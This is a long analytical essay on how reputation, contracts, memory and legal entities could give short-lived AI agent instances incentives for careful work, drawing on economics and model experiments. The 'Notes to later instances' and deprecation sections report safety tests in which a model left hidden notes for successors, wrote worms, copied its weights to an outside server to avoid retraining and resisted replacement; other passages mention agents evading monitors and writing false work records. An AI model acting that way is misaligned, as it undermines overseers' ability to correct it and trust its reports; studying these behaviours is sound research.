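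Restarts could also erase a bad record. After one bad batch, a client who began undecided thinks the agent is six times as likely to be careless as careful. If editing one sentence of the prompt returns those odds to even, tying reputation to the configuration has made it easier to escape a bad record. The operator should therefore have its own record that continues through every restart and includes how its earlier configurations turned out. Clients could then use the configuration's record to predict the next batch, and the operator's record would give the operator a reason to care how that batch turns out.

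### Constraints set in advance

Besides configuration binding, Hu and colleagues want monitors that check an agent's actions against a declared specification in real time, and software that restricts or stops the agent if it departs from that specification. They aim to make an agent's trustworthiness irrelevant rather than try to establish it.

For some acts, a technical control clearly works better than reputation. A firm's payment system can block any transfer to recently changed bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier. The block works from the first invoice, even if the agent gives the future no weight.

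Careful checking is much harder to constrain. A monitor can confirm that the agent opened the delivery note, but it is harder to confirm that the agent compared the quantities properly. If the firm could specify and verify that comparison, it would have little need for a relational contract. Constraints therefore suit acts that a firm can define in advance, but they don't cover much of the work for which firms depend on reputation.

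A company also has to write the specification and run the monitor. A client who can't inspect either will probably ask how well that company's systems have worked for others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to evade monitoring and that nobody has yet explored how the mechanisms would work together.

### Names that outlive the people behind them

Firms already have reputations that survive complete changes of staff. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, explained this by separating the lasting name from the people who use it. In his model, a seller who is active for only a short time buys a name that she can resell at the same price unless she has abused it, in which case it is worthless.

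Suppose again that honest work under a good name earns 10 a period and cheating earns 50 once, but that each owner keeps the name for only one period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer will pay up to 100 for the name, because honest work earns her 10 and lets her resell the name next period for 100, which is worth 90 today. Cheating would earn her only 50, so she stays honest even though she will be gone next period. Cheating becomes more profitable than honesty if the discount factor falls below 0.8, the same threshold as for an owner who stays in business forever.

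The price lasts only as long as each owner expects to find another buyer. If everyone knew who the last owner would be, the arrangement would unravel, just as a relational contract does when its last month is known.

In this model, the owner of a firm whose AI staff turns over hourly has an incentive to protect the firm's name, even if the owner plans to sell it next month. The staff's turnover doesn't matter as long as the owner controls how they work. Control may be easier with AI staff than with human staff, because the owner can quickly give each new instance the same instructions. But an instance neither buys the name nor receives anything when the owner sells it, so the name gives the instance no incentive.

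Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 how staff can discipline one another in an organisation that outlasts them all. Suppose an office has three bookkeepers. Each stays for three months, and one is replaced every month. A bookkeeper counts the effort of careful work as a loss of 10, and the work adds 24 to a bonus pool that the three share equally. Her share is only 8, so looking at a single month alone, she would rather shirk.

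The office can adopt a custom that the two newer bookkeepers work and the one about to leave doesn't have to. The newer ones then gain 6 each and the leaver gains 16. If a bookkeeper in her second month shirks, she gains 2 now, but the custom collapses and she loses the 16 she would have had next month. The custom is stable if the discount factor is above about 0.21. It can last even though each bookkeeper knows when she will leave, because the office itself has no final month.

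Hours could replace months in this example, but the instances would have to overlap, and each new one would have to see whether the others still followed the custom. The easy last hour would also have to be worth something to them. Instances in a swarm don't overlap in this way if they all start and finish together. An operator could stagger them, but it would then be paying for some instances to do careless work.

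Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, shows that when clients can't observe changes in a name's ownership, good firms are never the only ones to buy good names. If clients believed that only good firms bought them, any owner of a good name could immediately charge a high price, so bad firms would want one too. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), Tadelis finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so a name can be informative without guaranteeing that a good firm owns it.

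Economists disagree about whether trade in names improves conduct. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, examines how it affects the effort of owners who would otherwise have little reason to work hard near retirement. Filipovich (2000) finds in several model economies that it doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that it may reduce what even good sellers earn from their reputation while they work, though these sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire.

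An AI agent's operator can sell the agent's name, or keep the name and replace the model. An operator who keeps the name bears any later fall in its value, so a buyer who plans to exploit a good name for a month and then disappear is more dangerous. Clients would be safer if the record showed changes of owner as well as changes of configuration.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents in two. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the units themselves.

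They imagine a user in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility. An investigator trying to solve the thin problem would have to find the person the responsible agent was acting for. Solving the thick problem would require a court to know which of these systems to penalise so that similar ones behaved differently in future.

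Arbel and colleagues explain the thick problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can do as she likes. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair, depending on what their training has led them to pursue.

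Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is insufficient because the principal may be abroad, have no money or be unable to supervise every action. They say that making a human pay for harm that no human could practicably have prevented does not deter such harm. They also argue that if a Walmart employee murders several people, the law must be able to punish the employee and not only Walmart.

Operator liability gives a company a reason to test its agent, limit the agent's permissions and buy insurance, because the company must pay for the agent's errors. Even if nobody could have prevented a particular error, the company can still decide not to use an agent for that task. It also has more control over an AI agent than an employer has over an employee, because it can choose the agent's instructions and test the agent on a thousand old cases first. Operator liability fails when the operator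 has no money or can't be found.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to solve both problems. An A-corp is owned by humans and run by AIs, and it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners' identities are on record, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.

An AI manager holds a secret digital key that authorises the corporation's actions. It can issue more limited permissions to other AIs, for example to make purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks these credentials against a public registry. Any action taken under the corporation's credentials legally counts as the corporation's own, so it can't escape liability by blaming a subordinate AI.

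This would provide thin identity fairly directly, since a victim could trace an action to the corporation and then to its owners. The corporation could also plausibly carry a reputation. It outlasts its instances, has assets to lose, and costs money to register and fund, so its owners can't replace it for free.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so that owners normally risk only what they have invested. Suppose a corporation has 10,000 in assets and its agent might misdirect a payment of 50,000. A precaution that costs 300 would lower the risk from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents an expected loss of 500, but it saves the corporation only 100, since the corporation can lose no more than its 10,000 in assets. The corporation would need at least 30,000 in assets to recover the cost of the precaution.

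Courts can sometimes hold owners personally liable if the owners underfunded a company, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who directly order wrongdoing aren't protected either. Clients could refuse to deal with corporations that have too little money, but someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle can't choose the other party in advance. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect that registration will eventually have to be compulsory for AIs that take significant actions in public.

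On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a similar proposal, a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused. Arbel and colleagues, who describe the bill in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, object that the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of ownership, so a victim might not be able to find out which company to sue.

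The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised the plan, arguing that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the law can control them better if they have registered names and assets. But a legislature doesn't need to create AI-run companies to require every agent to present its operator's credentials, so the reply is a good argument for a registry but a weaker one for the new kind of company.

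The case for AI-run companies depends more on thick identity. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would develop it without anyone having to work out what the AIs inside them want:

1. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and only AIs with its credentials can use them.
3. The AI that holds the main key therefore loses if the corporation's assets shrink.
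4. It gives wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest.
5. The corporation as a whole comes to pursue a coherent set of goals. Corporations that trust the wrong AIs run out of money and disappear.
6. Because damages and fines reduce its resources, the surviving corporation takes precautions against harm.

Arbel and colleagues admit that AIs may misjudge their own goals and those of other AIs, and they rely on these errors being corrected as badly run corporations fail. In a footnote, they consider an owner who doesn't want the AIs to spend money on goals of their own and who might take out all the assets as dividends and close the corporation. A different owner might promise to let the AIs use some of the assets as a kind of salary. The AIs would have no legal standing to enforce that promise, so it would be a relational contract.

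The third step is the weakest. An instance that only aims to finish the current batch needs enough computing power for that batch, and damages that the corporation pays a year later don't hinder it. If a new instance takes over the key every hour, the step holds only if each instance cares about what its successors will be able to do. That already assumes much of the coherence that the argument is meant to explain.

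Competition might not correct this quickly. It eliminates corporations that lose money, but a corporation whose AIs ignore fraud that is slow to surface could be profitable for years. The human owner has money at stake throughout, and can replace the model or rewrite its instructions as soon as the losses appear.

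## Whether an agent whose run ends can care about what follows

Later business can't motivate an instance that gives no weight to anything after its run. A short argument suggests that this describes every instance:

1. The prospect of a reward changes what an agent does only if the agent gives that reward some weight.
2. An instance receives nothing after its run ends.
3. Therefore, rewards that come after the run can't change what the instance does.

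"Caring" about the future means here only that the prospect of later events makes some actions more likely.

The premise about weight is nearly true by definition. The premise that an instance receives nothing later usually holds, but it depends on the operator, who can save the text of a run and load it into the same model a month later. The model will then continue from where it stopped. A run ends permanently only when nobody can restore both its text and the model's weights.

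Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that agents care only about what they themselves receive. This is often false of people. A bookkeeper in her last week may write careful instructions for her successor, although she will never benefit from them.

### Preferences that reach past the run

A self-regarding preference concerns what happens to the agent itself, while an outcome-regarding preference concerns how the world goes, regardless of who is there to see it. If an invoice agent's policy favours only finishing the current batch quickly, nothing after the run matters to it. If the policy favours the firm never paying a forged invoice, next month's forgeries matter to the agent too, whichever instance handles them, and it would have a reason to warn later instances about a suspicious supplier.

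The firm wouldn't need to reward such an instance, because its goals already match the firm's. Future rewards are useful when an agent's goals extend past its run but differ from the firm's. For example, if the policy favours a large computing budget for later instances that use the same account, the firm can make that budget depend on the current instance's work.

How much weight would an instance have to give its successors? Take the earlier arrangement in which the firm pays a fixed fee in advance and ends the relationship after a month with an overpayment. Careful work then required a monthly surplus of at least 20/δ − 18 for the bookkeeper. If a new instance takes over each month, and each counts its successors' surplus at a fraction w of its own, the minimum becomes

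(20/δ − 18) / w.

At δ = 0.9, this is about 4 if w is 1, about 8 if w is 0.5, and 42 if w is 0.1. Careful work adds 20, so the arrangement is viable only if w is at least about 0.21.

An instance that works to keep its weights in service is acting in its own interest only if it counts every copy as itself, but the firm can use its preference that the weights stay in service as an incentive either way.

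### Notes to later instances

Hadfield and Koh cite a case from safety testing in which Claude, expecting someone to wipe its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. The original account, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), doesn't mention a memory wipe. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model, found cases of it trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes to future instances. All of these attempts aimed to undermine the developers' intentions, and Apollo thought they would probably have failed in practice.

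Apollo's tests were artificial. Most used instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary assistant's instructions, and the fictional companies had names like "SocialMedia Co." The early version also tended to obey harmful instructions, a fault that Anthropic later reduced. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but it judged from similar scenarios that the model behaved roughly like others in use.

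The notes therefore show that an instance can act through later instances when it has a goal it can't complete in its own run. They are poor evidence that the model has such goals unprompted, because the testers generally supplied the goal. An operator could supply one too, for example by instructing every invoice instance to keep the firm's overpayments low over the whole year.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model found planted evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for Wagner, the Russian mercenary company. It copied what it took to be its weights to an outside server and wrote a log for "future instances". In the log, it said it was preserving a version that nobody had trained for military purposes, which is a reason based on outcomes. Anthropic saw such copying only rarely and in extreme scenarios, and a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its action.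 An agent that cared only about outcomes should also accept a more capable successor with the same values, yet Claude Opus 4 often resisted even such a replacement in tests.

A note has an effect only if a later instance acts on it. Anthropic also tested whether one would, by telling an instance that it had already escaped from the company's servers and giving it a file of notes on its progress. The instance generally carried on with the plan. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference, with the instance treating the earlier one as a user giving instructions. A later instance may thus pursue an earlier one's goal without having its own preference for it.

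Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This broad finding does not show whether prompts like Apollo's would still produce hidden notes.

### Care that comes from training

An instance may also work carefully with no future in view, because its training favoured policies that did so.

Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated clients. Each client has up to ten batches of invoices and leaves after the first bad one. The model's score is the number of batches it handles, minus a small penalty for each step it takes. A careful policy with a 0.9 chance of a clean batch handles 6.5 batches per client on average, compared with 1.7 for a careless policy with a 0.4 chance. Training makes actions more likely if they led to high scores, so the model becomes careful. When a firm then uses it for a single batch, it still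 checks the delivery notes, even though no later batch depends on how it does.

The trained model's care comes from selection rather than deterrence. The threat of losing a client deters a bookkeeper if she would take less care without it. Past scores fixed the model's habit, and the firm's real threats don't alter its weights. One test is to announce that the client will leave tomorrow whatever happens. The work should become less careful if the threat was producing the care, and stay the same if the care is a fixed habit.

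The distinction is less sharp if the simulated clients sometimes announced their last batch. Training would then have favoured care on the early batches and fewer steps on the last one, because the client was leaving anyway. The resulting policy would respond to an announced ending much as a self-interested bookkeeper does.

Training usually credits an action only with the score of its own episode. A run that gives up some of its score to help a later run gets no credit for the help, so ordinary training does little directly to favour concern for later runs. A developer could change this by scoring several linked runs together.

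Care that training has selected works at δ = 0, on the last job and without memory, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But it may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. If every simulated fraud involved a wrong quantity or total, the agent may learn only to compare quantities and miss a real fraud that comes as a polite letter about new bank details. A bookkeeper who stands to lose a client has a reason to look for whatever might go wrong, including frauds she has never seen. Selection also favours only what the scoring can detect, so it may produce reports that merely sound thorough.

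### Copies that choose alike

In the earlier calculation with 99 copies, the incentive was strong if each copy reasoned that the others would do as it did, and tiny if it treated their choices as fixed. Copies with the same weights and the same input text assign the same probabilities to the next action, so they tend to choose alike.

Suppose two copies share a job. Careful work takes effort that lowers a copy's own payoff by 10, and the result raises each copy's payoff by 8. A copy that takes the other's choice as given therefore loses 2 by being careful. If the two always choose alike, each gains 16 from care and loses 10 to effort. More generally, suppose one copy's care is associated with an increase of ρ in the probability that the other is careful. Counting that increase, care is worthwhile if 8 + 8ρ is at least 10, so ρ must be at least 0.25.

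Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should consider what its choice indicates about another copy's choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and neither copy's choice causes the other's. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take into account that its choice is good evidence of what the other copy will do. Which theory better describes a given language model is an empirical question, and the answer may change with the prompt.

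Cooperation is possible without settling this dispute if programs can read each other's code, as in work by Tennenholtz from 2004 that Hadfield and Koh cite. Suppose two people each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Neither person gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would then refuse to cooperate. Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a single encounter. But the incentive to keep the program applies to the people who submit it, and an AI instance doesn't choose its own weights.

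A custom that benefits successive copies can also break down if each copy is self-regarding. Suppose writing good notes takes an instance 3 units of effort and saves its successor 10. If every instance writes them, each one with a predecessor comes out 7 ahead. But by the time an instance decides whether to write notes, it has already read its predecessor's, and it keeps that benefit whether or not it writes its own. A self-regarding instance that reasons only from that point on would skip the notes and save the 3 units. The custom survives if something settles the policy in advance, such as training or the operator's instructions.

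Random word choice, which most models use to some degree, and differences in invoices or memory stores limit how closely copies match. Where copies do match, the firm may not benefit. If it offers a prize to the better of two copies, a copy that decides independently gains by working harder than the other. Two copies that reason as one each expect half the prize however hard they both work, so they have no reason to make the effort.

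### Measuring patience

Researchers have started to measure how language models weigh smaller, sooner rewards against larger, later ones. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a 27-question test of such choices between sums of money that psychologists give to people. From the answers they estimated a discount rate k, under which a sum D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. People have a k of about 0.013, while the models' rates were below 0.005, or three to eight times lower. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and $87 or more to a model.

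This apparent patience was not stable. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away that only the six-month option could meet. Their main model, a small version of Qwen3, chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tried, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

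*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts further doubt on the idea that a single discount rate describes a model. Any chooser, patient or impatient, should be less willing to wait as the delay grows and more willing as the extra money grows. Most models in the study didn't show this pattern, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was among the more erratic. The formula still produces a value for k when choices are this irregular, but that value predicts little.

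It is also unclear whose patience these tests measure, since no model receives the money. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly smaller sums sooner. When asked how it knew its answer, the model said that it had no preferences or use for money and had estimated what people commonly choose. That explanation may be no more reliable than the choices, but it would account for them. Even if the answers were perfectly consistent, an operator couldn't infer from them whether the prospect of a larger budget next month makes an agent open a delivery note today.

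An operator may also be able to adjust an agent's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the Qwen model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds that it preferred long-term answers over short-term ones by about 3.4. They call this evidence suggestive, and stronger settings made the model's writing worse.

### Promising a bonus in the prompt

Su tested incentives on two language models using 60 real tasks, 15 of each of four kinds: finding a free 90-minute slot in several calendars, adding up filtered tables, answering questions from linked documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. A program could check every answer.

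Su presented each task in neutral wording and again with the claim that a bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. Each version ran at two levels of resources, for 240 runs in total. At the basic level, a small DeepSeek model had one attempt and up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. At the higher level, the more valuable tasks went to a larger Kimi model with up to 3,000 tokens, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt after a failure.

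| Wording | Resources | All tasks solved | Calendar tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Basic | 90% | 60% |
| Bonus and job at stake | Basic | 87% | 53% |
| Neutral | Higher | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus and job at stake | Higher | 100% | 100% |

The wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large). The higher resource level raised success on the calendar tasks, the hardest kind, from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. Su's abstract reports p = 0.008 for this gain, but the results section reports that figure for the overall gain under the bonus wording and p = 0.032 for the overall gain under neutral wording.

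Su concludes that words don't work as an incentive but actually allocating resources does. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a larger model with more time and a second attempt will solve more tasks whether or not it has any motive. Su also assigned models according to the value of the task, not the agent's past performance. No agent could earn more resources by working carefully, so nothing in the experiment functioned as a future reward.

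The null result for wording is also hard to interpret. The model may give no weight to a bonus or a job. It may give them weight but rightly disbelieve the prompt, since nobody was going to pay it. Or it may already have been doing its best. Nearly all the tasks outside the calendar group were too easy to leave room for improvement, and the calendar failures may reflect a lack of ability. With only 15 informative tasks, the test would also have missed a modest effect.

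A better test would keep the model and its resources fixed, use tasks that the model can do but often does carelessly, and vary only whether careful work earns a reward for later instances.

### What a principal could offer

A principal can give an agent something during its run, such as more computing time or permission to decline a task. A reward given after the run ends has to benefit something else that the agent's policy takes into account, such as its successors, its weights or a cause.

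In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences about future models, but not to act on those preferences. One of its reasons is that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. Anthropic introduced versions of both.

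The promise to keep weights is fairly credible because it costs Anthropic little, so the company has little temptation to break it. Keeping every model available to the public would cost much more, since by Anthropic's account the expense grows roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic kept it available afterwards, but The Decoder describes this as an exception made partly because the model was popular, with no similar commitment for later models.

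These promises can't reward careful work, because Anthropic keeps the weights of every released model regardless of how well it performed. They may instead reduce what a model stands to lose from being replaced, and so weaken any tendency to resist replacement. The exception for a popular model would, if anything, encourage models to please their users, and users seldom find out when a model has skipped a step such as opening a delivery note.

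Some AI safety researchers have proposed going further and making deals with AI systems. A developer might promise to spend money on a model's goals, or to run it again later, if it reveals that its goals differ from the developer's. The case for this is that the information could be worth far more than the payment. Like the long-lived firm that pays a series of short-lived bookkeepers, the developer has a reason to keep its word to one model if later models will find out whether it did.

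Later models could learn from their training text whether a developer kept its promises. About 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment ended up in the training data of Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes behaved as if it were in that experiment, and referred to a fictional chicken company from it. This shows that published records can affect a model's weights, but this model had absorbed fiction as fact. A model might have just as much trouble telling a developer's real record of kept promises from an invented one.

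Safety testing also makes offers to models less credible, because testers regularly tell models false stories. If 99 out of 100 offers are tests in which nobody pays, a reward worth 100 to the model has an expected value of 1. A developer could solve this by paying even when the offer was a test, though this would cost more.

The developer also has to know what to offer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 claimed goals that ranged from silly to malicious, and even the finished model occasionally stated goals that Anthropic thought it had made up on the spot. Rewarding confessions could make such inventions more common. If 10 instances in 1,000 have a real fault and all of them report it, while 2% of the others invent one, about two-thirds of the confessions would be false. The developer would have to verify each report before rewarding it, so a deal would do little to uncover faults that the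 developer cannot confirm.

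## What memory restores and what it does not

An operator can easily give an AI agent memory between runs by saving a file at the end of each run and passing it to the next instance. How much this restores depends on who can read the file, who can change it, and how the agent responds to its contents.

### Three places to keep a record

The history between a firm and its invoice agent can be kept in the agent's memory store, in the firm's files, or in a register that outsiders can read. Relational contracts, reputation and career concerns each require a different party to have access to it.

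| Mechanism | Who has to see the record | Where it can be |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays a bonus after the work | The next instance, to learn whether the firm paid | Memory store or open register |
| The firm replaces a careless agent | The firm | The firm's files |
| Reputation with other clients | Clients who have never used the agent | Open register |
| Career concerns within one firm | Whoever assigns the next job | The firm's files |
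| Career concerns in a wider market | Other firms | Open register |

If the firm's only threat is to replace a careless agent, the agent doesn't have to remember anything. The firm needs the results, and each new instance needs to know the rule, which can be one sentence in its instructions.

A promised bonus is harder to make credible. An open register could show the next instance whether the firm pays, but only if the register covers clients as well as agents. The reputation registry in ERC-8004 collects clients' feedback on agents, which would help a firm avoid a bad agent but wouldn't show an agent which firms break their promises.

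### A forgetful agent with an accurate file

Suppose an agent forgets everything between runs but reads an accurate file of the history at the start of each one. In game theory, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, so this agent can follow any strategy that an agent with a memory could follow.

The file can be very short. If the agent stops working carefully for any firm that has ever withheld a bonus, the file only has to record whether the firm has done so. A rule that tolerates one missed bonus in any six months requires the last six entries.

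A memory file is a worse substitute for memory when the rule an agent follows depends on something that only an earlier instance knew. A bookkeeper who skipped the delivery notes in March remembers this in April and can go back to them. If an AI instance skips them, later instances won't know unless it writes this down, and it may have a reason not to.

The file also does not change how much weight the agent gives to later payoffs. If a long-lived firm pays a bonus for each batch, an instance that values the bonus and reads an accurate file can keep up its side of the arrangement as well as an agent that remembers. But an instance that is indifferent to its successors can read that careless agents lose the account and still have no reason to be careful.

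### When the firm can edit the file

In the earlier example, the firm promises a bonus of 20 for a clean batch, and careful work leaves the firm 12 a month better off than careless work. If the firm keeps the only file on its payments, it can withhold the bonus, enter "paid" and show the file to the next instance. If the instance believes the file, the firm still gets careful work and saves an average of 18 a month in bonuses.

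If the instance understands the firm's position, it ignores the file and works carelessly. The firm then loses the 12 a month, worth 240 in total at δ = 0.95, even if it has never missed a payment. An honest firm would pay up to 240 to give up the power to edit the file.

Current models may be closer to the trusting kind of agent. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model play a game repeatedly while seeing the last 80 rounds. In one test they replaced up to 78 of those rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, but less when more of the real rounds remained. Although nobody in this game was hiding a broken promise, the result suggests that a model may treat an edited history as real.

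If both parties keep a copy of the record, a mismatch shows that someone has changed one, but not who. The software can also add to each entry a fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the later fingerprints. The firm could recompute all the fingerprints, so an outsider has to hold the latest one. Neither method helps if the firm never records a missed payment, so it would be better to let each instance check the account into which the firm pays bonuses.

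An instance can write in the agent's own memory store that it checked every delivery note when it didn't, so a firm shouldn't judge the agent by that store alone.

### How forgetting can hurt or help

An instance with no file may not know how far a job has progressed. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein made this kind of problem famous in 1997 with the example of an absent-minded driver. His road has two exits that look the same, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and missing both 1.

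The absent-minded driver can't tell the two exits apart, so he has to follow the same rule at both. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always drives on. His best rule is to drive on with probability 2/3 each time, which gives him 4/3 on average. If he could make a mark on the dashboard at the first exit, he would know to leave at the second and would get 4.

The example is also a puzzle about rational choice. Under this plan, when the driver reaches an exit, there is a 0.6 chance that it is the first. If he then picks a new probability of driving on for both exits, his best choice is 1/3, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that he controls only his choice at the exit in front of him, and that the original plan therefore remains optimal. Successive instances of a model face the same question as copies running side by side, which is whether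 one instance should treat its choice as settling what the others do.

Forgetting hurts cooperation between two parties because neither can reward or punish what it doesn't recall. But it can help when mistakes happen. Suppose the firm's payment software fails to send the bonus in 2% of months, and agents can't tell a failure from a broken promise. If later agents never forget, the first failure, which comes after 50 months on average, ends careful work permanently. If the file covers only the last two months, agents work carelessly for two months after a failure and then resume careful work, which therefore goes on about 96% of the time.

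The memory can also be too short to deter the firm from withholding the bonus. With a one-month memory, the firm loses one month's gain of 12, worth 11.4 today, which is less than the 20 it keeps by not paying the bonus. With a two-month memory, the lost gains are worth 22.2 today, so two months is just long enough.

Forgetting the date can also help sustain cooperation. In a job that ends after exactly twelve months, cooperation unravels if the agent reasons backwards from the last month, but an agent that can't tell which month it is in can't reason this way. Hadfield and Koh point to recent theoretical work on designing what an agent remembers.

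### Longer histories and less cooperation

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues varied what agents could recall and kept their future the same. Copies of one model played a game for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told them that another round would follow with a probability of 99%, and to aim for long-term reward. They tested seven openly available models with nine lengths of visible history, from 0 to 80 rounds, and ran each combination three times. They used four games:

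- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot that benefits all of them.
- In the Trust Game, one player can entrust money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a sum. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other.

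These are some of the rates of cooperation they found:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
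| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

A short history usually raised cooperation a great deal, but longer histories then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, by the researchers' count. They call the decline in these 18 cases severe, but one of them is Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell by only three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues think an occasional defection stays in view for many rounds and prompts retaliation, which adds more defections to the history. When they paired a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the copy with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often. They also counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that, with long histories, words of cooperation such as "trust" became rarer while words of suspicion such as "betray" remained about as common.

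Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline. With 80 past rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the Trust Game without reasoning but only 7% of the time with it, its largest gap in any game. Sometimes reasoning helped. In the same game, Gemma-3-12B earned 6.3 a round with reasoning and about 4.1 without it, which is barely more than the payoff from mutual defection.

### The same partner or a new one

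Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used the same four games to compare several ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to maximise its own points. They ran each match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the repeated games, agents saw the last three rounds, and another round followed with a probability of 0.8. On a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate, the average payoffs were:

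| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, whose own record the agent sees | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of that partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| A third party that can act for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| A binding contract for payments between players | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, full records, delegation and contracts can all sustain cooperation among rational agents, though repetition and full records require further rounds to be likely enough. Theory alone therefore didn't predict these gaps. The difference between the two kinds of record may be due to chance, because the margins of error are about 0.14 and 0.10.

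When partners changed, the models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A public record can't encourage agents to cooperate if others treat those with a good record worse than those with none.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), buyers could recognise sellers but couldn't see how those sellers had treated other buyers. Each simulated market had four sellers competing for four buyers, all of them GPT-5.1 agents. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. One treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while the other cost 2 and solved only the small one. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could also stay out of the market and receive 1.6. A firm that buys invoice checking has a similar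 difficulty, because it can't tell how much checking a batch needed.

One-shot markets (50 per condition) mostly broke down unless Erlei and Meub imposed liability or instructed sellers to care about total welfare. In repeated markets (15 per condition, with 16 rounds each), most buyers came to participate as prices fell, but sellers kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. Letting buyers recognise sellers often slightly reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment, with no consistent effect on welfare.

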